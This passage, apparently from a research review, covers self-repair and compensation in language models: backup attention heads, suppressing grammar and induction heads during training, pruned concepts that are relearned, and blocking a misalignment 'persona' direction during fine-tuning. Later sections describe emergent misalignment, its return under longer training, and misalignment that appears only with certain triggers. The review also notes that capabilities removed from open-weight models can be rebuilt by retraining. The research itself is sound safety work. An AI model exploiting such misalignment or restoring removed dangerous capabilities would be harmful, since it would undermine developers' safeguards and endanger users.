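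The evidence for an exact straight line is weaker. The group fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two doses in between. The lines captured 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points did better. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits. All of these results come from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token.

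The group also applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup heads. The copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had the strongest response, seven times that of the next head.

The word "counterweight" can mislead, because a negative γ means only that a component supports the answer more as the core weakens. The component may have supported the answer from the start. For example, one part of an attention head in Mistral had an own value of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08, so it contributed about +0.22 in the intact model, yet it still counts as a counterweight. The data for such components fit an increase in support as well as they fit a decrease in opposition. The dose study makes a hidden switch unlikely in the components it tested, but it does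 not show that all self-repair comes from components opposing the answer less.

Ahmad and colleagues also found a much smaller role for LayerNorm than Rushing and Nanda had. In the three neurons they checked, it could explain at most 4.5% of the response. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Deleting a signal usually shrinks the running sum, but replacing it with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that LayerNorm has a real effect when a component is deleted.

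### How much of the repair comes from backups

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the different contributions separately. They ablated the heads that bring the right name to the output in the IOI task and split the result as follows:

loss at the output = lost direct effect − released suppression − backup response − effect of normalization

When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Copy-suppressing heads that subtracted less supplied 0.32 of this, about a third, and the backup response supplied 0.51. Most of the remainder came from normalization. The backup figure is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, so it may include some neurons that merely subtract less.

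Self-repair was also weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. When ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, the model with 410 million parameters restored slightly more than it had lost, while the one with 12 billion parameters restored only about 0.12 logits. One reason is that the larger model's copy-suppressing heads normally subtracted only 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model, so it had less suppression to release.

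The larger model still had backups. When Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits from it, the damage was 0.58 logits, and this rose to 0.88 when they also held the main backup heads at their normal output so that those heads could not respond. It took 34 heads to account for most of the positive response at 12 billion parameters, but only one at 1 billion. They suggest that opposing changes among many heads may partly cancel out, but did not test this. If the pattern holds beyond this one task, deleting a component from a large model does more immediate damage than from a small one, but the remaining backups are harder to list.

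### Finding backups by ablating components together

A backup that does little in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, described a way to tell them apart:

1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main heads, such as the three name movers, and leave them off.
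3. Ablate each candidate again and rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In Gong and colleagues' version of the IOI test, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. As a group, these heads were clearly contributing before the removal, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

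Given a known backup head and another head, each picked at random, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time. To test whether any similar damage would reveal the same heads, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that disrupted the model about as much. The rate fell to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Holding the normalization divisors fixed in the original test raised the rate from 94% to 98%, so LayerNorm had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

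They also removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal output. This caused a further loss of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The result confirms that the changes in these heads matter, but it does not distinguish recruitment from release, because holding a head fixed blocks both.

The method is less proven elsewhere. The ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a list of the main components. Researchers have one for the IOI task after years of study, but a developer who wants to remove a model's ability to help with biological weapons would first have to find the components responsible.

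### Consequences for removal

Deleting only the name movers from GPT-2 Small would leave the behaviour almost intact, even though those components normally contribute most to it. A developer who removes a capability by deleting components should therefore test the behaviour itself, and look for backups with the main components already off. The IOI task and the factual prompts need only one correct token, so they provide little evidence about how well a model could repair a skill that takes many steps.

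The weights stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so whatever restored the output was already in the network before the ablation. Self-repair is therefore evidence that the removal was incomplete from the start, not that a network rebuilds what it has lost. If a developer also deletes the backups and the behaviour disappears, running the model again will not bring it back.

Self-repair could even slow rebuilding if training resumes. If GPT-2 Small had to choose only between the two names, its loss would be about 0.028 at the average logit difference of 3.56, and about 0.033 after the 5% drop in that difference that followed the ablation of the name movers. Because the backups already make up for most of the name movers' lost effect, gradient descent would have only a weak signal to build new ones.

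## Networks trained with one mechanism suppressed

Ablating a head in a finished model can reveal only the backups that training has already built. If researchers discourage a mechanism from the first step of training, gradient descent has the whole run to find another way to perform the same function. This is the closest neural-network counterpart to a gene knockout. Researchers have tried it on attention to grammar and on copying, with very different results.

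### Grammar heads in BERT

BERT is a language model trained to predict missing tokens from the words on both sides. Training hides 15% of the tokens in each passage. As the model learns to predict them, some of its attention heads start to track grammar without being taught it.

Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which each word, apart from the main one, attaches to a parent. In "Birds build ugly nests", "ugly" attaches to "nests" and "nests" to "build". One attention head might link adjectives to their nouns while another links verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). To measure it, they picked the best head for each kind of link and counted how often that head attended most strongly to the right word.

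In ordinary training, the structure appears abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the model gets much better at BLiMP, a grammar test with 67,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has one correct sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and one incorrect sentence, such as "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

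This order of events suggests that the heads make the grammar possible, but other evidence pointed the other way. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with a stronger structure were no better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened in the training itself by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

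γ = highest attention from the first word to the second in any head + highest attention from the second word to the first in any head

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative one promotes it. The group used an automatic parser to find the linked pairs and set λ to 0.001 to suppress the structure. Even this small value can add substantially to the loss, because a passage of 512 tokens contains many pairs. If 400 pairs each scored 1, the penalty would add 0.4 to a prediction loss of about 1.8.

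Because γ is the highest value across all heads, the network can't avoid the penalty by moving the function from one head to another. It could still reduce the penalty by spreading the attention thinly over several heads.

Chen and colleagues trained each version of the model from three random seeds, with these average results:

| Training | Prediction loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
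|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

With so few runs, the standard errors on the grammar scores reach five percentage points, but lasting suppression clearly did harm. The structure did not form, and the sudden improvement in grammar never came. Grammar did not recover over another 200,000 steps, although the prediction loss kept falling. The lasting damage was mostly to grammar, since the suppressed model nearly caught up on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, averaging 0.73 against the ordinary model's 0.74.

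The suppressed model still scored 12 points above chance, about half the ordinary model's margin. Some of the test may not need these heads, or the network may have learned another way to handle part of it.

### The alternative strategy

About 6,000 steps into training, the suppressed model's loss began to fall sharply, well before the ordinary model's did, and for a while the suppressed model was ahead. Chen and colleagues concluded that it had found an alternative strategy that competes with syntactic attention in ordinary training.

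They think this strategy relies on the content of distant words. In their tests, the model improved at filling blanks in long passages before it improved on short ones. Its attention also depended less on how far apart two words were. They caution that attention is an imperfect guide to the information a model uses.

If they are right, that would explain why the substitute lowered the loss without restoring grammar. A model that has learned that a passage is about birds can guess "nests" without working out the structure of the sentence, but the topic doesn't help it choose between "themselves" and "himself". Gradient descent replaced part of the heads' effect on the loss, and grammar accounted for only some of that effect.

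The failure under lasting suppression doesn't show that gradient descent can't rebuild a lost mechanism, because the penalty was still working against it. Chen and colleagues ran a better test by switching the penalty off partway through training. From then on, the prediction loss rewarded the grammar heads as usual, with no penalty against them.

The outcome depended on when the suppression ended. When it ended after 3,000 steps, before the alternative strategy had appeared, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. These models had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps (1.75 against 1.77), but the advantage was gone by 300,000. When the suppression continued well after the alternative strategy appeared, syntactic attention never rose suddenly, and the models ended with a higher loss than ordinary ones. Ending the suppression while the models were changing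 to the alternative strategy gave the worst results on every measure.

The pattern was the same when the group trained every model for 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so lack of time does not fully explain it, though a much longer run might still have brought the structure back. One plausible reason it did not return is that the alternative strategy had already removed much of the loss that the grammar heads would have reduced, and reassigning heads would have disrupted a working strategy. This is an example of the possibility raised earlier, that a network deprived of a component early on may settle into a different solution and stay there.

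The penalty may also have suppressed more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did pay them less attention. Chen and colleagues accept that something closely related to the structure could be responsible. Penalizing attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances would be a useful check.

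Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, applied the same penalty to two-layer GPT-2-style models, which read only from left to right. Grammar scores fell again, and fell further when the penalty was ten times as strong. The effect is therefore not limited to BERT, though this experiment has the same weakness.

### Copying by another route

Once an article has mentioned Marie Curie, a model that reads "Marie" again can usually predict "Curie". Induction heads do this using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. When "Marie" comes up again, the induction head attends to the token whose record matches "Marie", which is "Curie", and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next.

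Induction heads tend to form suddenly, with a sharp drop in the loss. Around the same time, models get better at in-context learning, or picking up a task from the prompt without any change to the weights. According to a 2022 hypothesis, many kinds of in-context learning begin when these heads form. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis by training models with little training pressure to copy.

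The researchers first tried to penalize the mechanism, as Chen's group had done with grammar. One version penalized the attention pattern of induction heads on random token sequences. The models learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept copying in natural text. A second version applied the penalty to the training text itself. This weakened the pattern everywhere, but the models could still repeat random sequences because their heads had learned to read the same information from a position next to the usual one.

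Resetting induction heads during training also failed to suppress them. Whenever a head in a smaller model began to look like an induction head, the group replaced its weights with random ones. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as it would have had without the resets. Training still rewarded copying in all these experiments, and the models kept learning ways to do it.

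Copying may have been much harder to suppress than grammar partly because the information an induction head needs is also available one position away, so a small change in attention is enough to avoid the penalty. Copying also helps with a very large share of tokens, so training strongly favors that change.

### Removing the reward for copying

The group then left the mechanism alone and changed what training rewarded. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the passage:

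leave out token j if (token j − 1, token j) = (token i − 1, token i) for some earlier i

The second time "Curie" follows "Marie", it contributes nothing to the loss, though the network still receives it as input. If "Curie" follows a different word, it counts toward the loss as usual, because an induction head could not have predicted it. This rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%) from the loss. Other researchers have similarly excluded chess moves from the loss.

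This kind of masking removes the reward for copying and also, to some extent, trains the model against it. If "Marie" comes up again and the next token counts towards the loss, that token can't be "Curie" or anything else that followed "Marie" earlier, because it would have been masked. Copying is therefore always wrong where the loss applies. Şahin and colleagues saw signs of this effect in their model, which became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on.

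The HAPAX model, which has a billion parameters, was trained in this way and compared with an ordinary model that started from the same weights. In the main test, the models read 25 random tokens and then had to repeat them. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

The HAPAX model also had fewer and weaker induction heads than the ordinary model. Each head's score was the average attention it paid to the token it should copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Even the heads that attended to the right token often did not copy it. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

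To check whether the HAPAX model copied poorly just because leaving out almost a third of the tokens gave it less to learn from, the group trained another model with the same number of tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, this control repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model, so the damage came from which tokens were left out rather than how many. The group trained the control for only 5,000 steps and used it only to measure copying and loss.

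Copying seems to have gradually returned later in training. If the ordinary model's repetition accuracy stayed near 94%, a 66% drop would put the HAPAX model at roughly 30% by the end, more than twice its level at 5,000 steps. One likely reason is that the masking missed near-copies. "National" with and without a space in front are different tokens, but the network represents them very similarly, so a head that copied one could still help to predict the other. Also masking tokens with similar representations removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss and left repetition accuracy 89% lower than in the ordinary model.

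Part of the mechanism may also form for other reasons. Previous-token heads, for example, help a model join words that the tokenizer has split. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Apparently, some heads have a slight tendency towards induction even with random starting weights, and it appears when they receive the right input.

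### In-context learning without much copying

The 2022 hypothesis predicts that a model with so little copying will be poor at in-context learning in general. To test this, the group used 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model must produce an answer it can't copy from the prompt. For instance, after examples that pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, the model should answer "Egypt" with "Cairo".

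With five examples in the prompt, the HAPAX model answered 19.5% correctly on average and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples and a model could copy it. When the researchers left the right answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability to answer from examples emerged at a similar point in training in both models.

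The main comparison used only one run of each kind, but two more pairs of runs on different hardware showed a similar pattern. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 30.3% and the ordinary model scored 18.4% with the right answers excluded.

This test probably overstates the HAPAX model's ability. One task is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the right answer is missing from the examples, they all show the wrong one, which misleads a model that copies and helps one that avoids repetition. The larger HAPAX model scored 86.7% on this task with the right answer excluded, but 28.8% without that restriction.

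Tasks with many possible answers are fairer tests, because excluding the right answer hardly changes the prompt. On four tasks about words, such as forming plurals and finding synonyms, the billion-parameter HAPAX model scored about 40% and the ordinary model 30%. Both did poorly at word translation, where HAPAX scored 6.1% and the ordinary model 4.3%. These results support the claim that abstractive learning survived, but they are weaker evidence that it improved, because the ordinary model may have lost points by copying wrong answers from the examples.

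The stricter version of HAPAX scored 12.8% on the 34 tasks with the right answers excluded, below the ordinary model's 15.1%. Perhaps abstractive learning needs a little of the copying that this version removed. But the stricter version also left out more than half of the training tokens, so losing other useful material could equally explain the result.

An older measure of in-context learning compares the loss at the 50th token of a passage with the loss at the 500th, on the assumption that a model which learns from context should predict later tokens better. By this measure, the HAPAX model misleadingly appeared to get worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues used only tokens that copying could not predict, the HAPAX model and the comparison model did not differ significantly.

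In a second experiment, Aoyama and Wilcox penalized the attention pattern of induction heads in their two-layer models and almost eliminated it. A similar loss-based score also fell, but that may reflect only the lost copying.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Compensation is easier to recognize when a task clearly requires the mechanism. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used such a task with very small models, with two layers of eight heads each. Each prompt contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so the model could find the right one only by matching the images and copying the label.

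The group used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradient descent trains the rest of the network. In one experiment, they kept a single head in the second layer and switched off the other seven from the start. They repeated this for each of the eight heads, and every one learned the task almost perfectly, only somewhat more slowly than the full network.

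In the full network, one head had become much stronger than the others. Accuracy was about 98% whether that head was the only one left in the second layer or the only one removed. The task required an induction head, but not any particular one, and removing seven eighths of the layer's heads from the start only delayed learning.

Clamping also helps explain why induction heads form so suddenly. Singh and colleagues divided the mechanism into three parts: recording the previous token, matching it, and copying the label. When they supplied the first part in perfect form, along with either matching or copying, the model learned the remaining part fairly smoothly. When it had to learn all three, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

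A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Suppose the strengths of the three parts are a, b and c, and the network does the task well when their product reaches a target T:

loss = ½ (T − abc)²

gradient for a = −(T − abc) × bc

Let T be 1 and a be close to zero. If b and c are both 0.1, the gradient for a is about 0.01 in size. If b and c are both 1, it is about 1, a hundred times as large. Each part therefore gets little training until the others work, which suggests that a suppressed mechanism will be slow to return if several parts are missing but could return quickly if it has kept most of them.

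### Compensation or independence

In BERT, suppressing the mechanism damaged grammar, so grammar probably depended on it. The penalty may instead have done the harm in some other way. A substitute appeared, but it restored little of the missing grammar. The HAPAX result is harder to interpret. The network may have developed a new way to learn from examples once training stopped rewarding copying. Or abstractive learning may never have depended on induction heads, in which case its survival is not compensation.

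Some evidence favours independence. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. Şahin and colleagues found that these heads still formed under HAPAX and mattered more for abstractive tasks than heads with high induction scores did.

Other results suggest that the HAPAX models do work differently. When the group ablated just the two strongest previous-token heads in the ordinary model, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. The HAPAX models' accuracy fell more gradually as the group ablated more of these heads, so the work appears to be spread across more heads. Previous-token heads have other uses, so this doesn't establish that the ordinary model relied on induction.

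Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads rather than suppress them, by adding short copying exercises to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This made the heads more active but did not reliably improve in-context learning. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer after training still hurt in-context learning more than ablating heads at random. The relative drop was largest in the models trained only on natural text, so ordinary models seem to use these heads. However, some of the tests involved choosing an item from a list, which copying can help with, so the result doesn't establish that models use these heads for abstractive tasks.

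A more direct control would be to ablate the ordinary model's induction heads and any backups after training, then test it on the 34 abstractive tasks with the right answers excluded. Ablating other heads of similar importance would provide a baseline. If performance stayed about the same, abstractive learning would not depend on induction heads, and the HAPAX model would have had nothing to compensate for.

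If performance collapsed, compensation would become more likely but not certain, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a trained network may fail when it suddenly loses a component that it could have learned to work without from the start. The next step would be to look for heads that contribute more to these tasks in the HAPAX model than in the ordinary one, and ablate them in both. Heads that compensate should be essential in the HAPAX model and matter much less in the ordinary one, as blocking *bag2* revealed the defects in zebrafish that had lost *bag3*.

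## Components cut out of a network that goes on training

To test directly whether gradient descent tends to rebuild whatever training still rewards, researchers can train a network on a task, cut out the parts it uses for that task, and then resume training on the same data. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* with three small language models, DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2.

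The researchers first fine-tuned each model to label every name in about 15,000 news sentences as a person, a location, an organization or something else. This training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data. They then tried to remove the concept of location names.

### Pruning the location neurons

To find the neurons that carry the concept, Lo and colleagues compared each neuron's average activity on location words with its average on other words:

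score of a neuron = | average activity on location words − average activity on other words |

They ranked all the neurons in the model by this score and pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero. Then they retrained the model on the same labelled sentences for up to eight epochs.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the names the model finds, and how many of its labels are right. These are averages over three runs for all types of name:

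| Stage | DistilBERT | DistilGPT2 | DistilGPT2 with random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| Just after pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs. In one run, its score on location names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning and then rose to 0.941. But the pruning was far from selective, since the model lost the ability to label names of every kind.

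As a control, random neurons were also pruned from DistilGPT2. This did much more damage than pruning the location neurons, so the ranking did not pick out the neurons the model most needed for the task. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that losing concept neurons triggers a distinctive response. A simpler explanation is that the randomly pruned model recovered more slowly because it was more badly damaged.

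### Where the concept reappeared

Before pruning, the neurons most closely tied to locations were concentrated in the last layers. After retraining, the last layer's share of these neurons in DistilBERT fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%, the largest of any layer. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and the layer before it gained the most. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly across the layers.

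These shares depend on how neurons rank against each other. Pruning the top half moves every surviving neuron up the ranking, whatever it has learned, so part of the shift may be automatic.

The words that activate a neuron most strongly are more direct evidence. One neuron had responded to surnames such as "Navarro" and "Peterson". After two epochs of retraining, it responded to "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another, in layer 5 of DistilBERT, had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After eight epochs, it still did, but it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

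Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons with a related earlier role were primed to take over. That would fit the zebrafish prediction that recovery depends on a related part, but the evidence is mixed. They scored similarity by comparing each neuron's top words before and after retraining, so a neuron that hardly changed also scores high. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored high whether or not they had picked up the concept. When they pruned person names from DistilBERT, the last two layers became the most closely tied to those names. Yet the average similarity in those layers was only 0.11 and 0.04, where 1 means the same meaning. Lo and colleagues warn against assuming a definite link.

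### The missing baseline

The models took only three epochs to learn the task originally, so recovering in two is not especially fast. The retraining data also included a correct label for every place name, so the models could relearn the lost concept directly from it. A better baseline would be a pretrained model with the same neurons removed before any training on the labelling task.

Labelling names is also an easy skill to rebuild, because a network can identify many place names from capital letters and neighbouring words. Like the one-word tests of self-repair, it is a poor guide to whether a network would rebuild skills that take many steps.

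Later work only partly fills these gaps. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) again studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. They damaged the name mover heads by fine-tuning the model on sentences that ended in a random name. After a few epochs of training on correct sentences, the same heads resumed their original function. This is repair rather than compensation, because the original heads were still in the network and could be retrained.

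Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned an undamaged model on correct sentences. One backup head became a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 logits in three epochs. Training can evidently turn a backup into a main component, so backups are likely replacements when someone deletes the main heads and continues training.

Developers also prune models to make them cheaper to run, then train them briefly to recover lost performance. According to *PASER* (2025), capabilities improve little if pruning has effectively removed the pathways behind them, regardless of the amount or quality of the recovery data. Because the recovery training is brief, this finding doesn't rule out slower rebuilding.

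Recovery does not always need data about the lost ability. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026), general instruction data raised a pruned model's average score by 0.010, compared with 0.005 for data from a specialist domain. The general data did slightly better even on the domain's own tests. Most of the gain was in following instructions, so the models may have become better at using knowledge they still had.

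### Adapting to random gates

Pruning removes parts that a network has learned to use. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) instead imposed an arbitrary restriction and measured how well the rest of the network adapted to it.

The restriction was a set of gates that score each pair of tokens and weaken the attention between them when the score is low. Learned gates adjust their scores during training, while random gates keep their initial scores. If the rest of the network can't adapt, random gates should do much more harm than learned gates because they often weaken useful connections.

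Aquino-Michaels added gates to all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and varied how many layers could adjust their attention weights. The results are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Layers free to adapt | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 |
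| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 |

Letting just two layers adapt closed 59% of the gap between random and learned gates. The learned-gate results barely changed, so the gap shrank because the random gates did less harm. Changes to a small part of a network can therefore compensate for much of a restriction. But even with eight adapting layers, perplexity with random gates remained well above the level with learned gates.

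In a model with 31 million parameters, trained end to end for 50,000 steps, the score was 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with random ones, a gap of only 2.2%. Aquino-Michaels presents this as consistent with the Qwen trend, but the gap closed for a different reason: the learned gates had become much less useful. When the same small model was first trained without gates and then frozen, it scored 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones. Training around random gates from the start therefore gave no better result than imposing them on a finished network. Aquino-Michaels suggests that a gate has trouble learning which connections matter while the rest of the network keeps changing.

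The small model is therefore poor evidence that a network can overcome a restriction if all its weights can adapt. Both gated versions did much worse than the ordinary model, which reached 37.32. The two set-ups also differed in the length and order of training, so the comparison is rough.

Aquino-Michaels proposes that adaptation depends on how many weights can respond. The small model had about 80 times as many parameters as its gates, but the experiments did not vary this ratio during joint training. In another run, the restriction changed at random on every pass through the network. The resulting model scored only 78.19 even with no restriction at test time, so using random changes to stop the network from adapting to the restriction hurt its performance.

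Random gates hinder everything the model does, so the whole training loss pushes the model to work around them. The push to work around a block aimed at a single behaviour may be much weaker.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks part of a network's activity during fine-tuning and removes the block afterwards. They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

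CAFT works on directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a concept. If h is the network's activity at some layer and v is a direction of length 1, the block replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The term h · v measures how strongly the concept is active. The subtraction sets this to zero and leaves activity in all other directions unchanged.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Both models were tested with the block lifted. The method requires interpretability work on every new model, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that it has not been tested across a wider range of models.

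Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar block on a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on insecure code using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Without a block, 4.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Blocking a "persona" direction, which separates misaligned from aligned answers, reduced this to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4%. With the persona block, the model still learned to write insecure code at nearly the same rate as with the random block (8.0% against 10.4%). These figures come from one training run per condition.

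With the block in place, the model still learned by another route to write insecure code, which is what the training data rewarded. Harmful answers on other subjects are a by-product of that training. Drake and Eberstadt argue that the persona is a shortcut, because when a method can change only a few weights, making the whole model more malicious is an easy way to make insecure code more likely. With the shortcut blocked, the model had to learn the coding habit itself. Once it had, there was no reason for it to become malicious when the block was lifted.

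Two further results support this account. At the start of fine-tuning, a push towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, while a push in a random direction had almost no effect. The push towards the persona also lowered the loss on secure code, but by less. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, the model learned to write insecure code and gave only 0.3% misaligned answers, even with no block in place. Once it had learned this, a push towards the persona hardly changed the loss.

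The type of block matters too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice and pushed the model's activity away from the persona direction throughout training. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, and they rose in all three runs. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that training compensated for the push by strengthening the persona, and that removing a direction can backfire if the training examples are openly harmful.

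Their push was not the same operation as CAFT's block, however. It subtracts a fixed amount s:

h′ = h − s v

The network can cancel this push by increasing h · v by s, and the increase remains when the push ends. Under CAFT's block, increasing h · v leaves h′ unchanged, so the gradient does not favor an increase. The medical result is therefore a warning about pushing against a concept, but it does not show that fully blocking the direction would also have failed.

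### When misalignment returns

A network can still get around a blocked direction by using others that do the same job. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice and penalized any strengthening of 20 internal features that they had linked to misalignment. After one epoch, 40% of answers were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 2.8% under a very strong penalty, which also made 12% of answers incoherent. Misalignment came back with longer training, reaching about 32% after two epochs at an intermediate penalty.

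To find out where the misalignment came from, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activity in the penalized layer with the original model's activity while the model wrote its answers, and the misalignment disappeared. Freezing all later layers during training had not prevented its return, so the signal probably passed through other features in the penalized layer. They searched again and found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalizing these as well kept the rate of misalignment lower.

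The shortcut account would predict this if several directions offer the same shortcut and the narrow task keeps rewarding it. Drake and Eberstadt trained for only one epoch, so their result does not show whether a full block would hold with longer training.

They also did not train the model further after lifting the block. Another defence penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that misalignment returns after minimal training without the penalty. The equivalent test for CAFT would be to lift the block and continue fine-tuning on insecure code. Testing only with ordinary questions could also miss some misalignment, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can leave misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain triggers.

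### Ablation and retraining measure different things

Ablating a component in a finished network measures how much that network relies on it, while training without the component measures how much the task needs it, given what else the network could use. In DistilBERT, removing half the neurons lowered F1 by 0.903 points immediately, but by only 0.009 points after eight epochs of retraining. An immediate drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a capability deleted from an open-weight model will stay removed if someone retrains it.

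Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared removing blocks of layers from a trained network with training a network without them. The networks label each position in a DNA sequence, and the blocks let them use information from further along the sequence. Removing the blocks after training appeared to lower accuracy by 8.3 times as much as training without them did on simulated genomes, and by 16.1 times as much on real human data.

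The removed blocks also contained normalization layers, which rescale activity using averages over the whole sequence and so give every position a summary of the rest. Ablation also removed part of that summary, but a network trained without the blocks could get it from its remaining normalization layers. When Tian normalized each position separately, the two measures nearly agreed. The same error is possible wherever a component also carries something that the rest of the network uses, though these networks were not language models.

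Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, as when backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) reports a large effect of this kind in small models that had learned to write vulnerable code. Switching off four internal features while the model ran left the rate of vulnerable code at 88%, but fine-tuning with those features switched off reduced it to 0%. This evidence is weak because there was no control model given the same fine-tuning with the features left on. It is also unclear whether the features were switched back on for the test.

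A network that resumes training after a cut keeps its other weights, unlike a new network trained without the part. Those weights may save training time without improving the final result. Tian cites 2019 work by Liu and colleagues, who found that new networks built in the pruned shape and trained from scratch could match fine-tuned pruned networks.

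## Unlearned facts that return after fine-tuning on other facts

Unlike pruning, which destroys chosen weights, unlearning keeps all the weights and adjusts them with further training until the model answers badly on a chosen subject. A developer can do this without knowing where the knowledge is stored, but can't tell from the bad answers whether it is gone. Deeb and Roger designed a test that often shows whether it is. In their experiments, models that seemed to have lost a set of facts recovered most of them after fine-tuning on different facts.

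### Three ways to make a model answer badly

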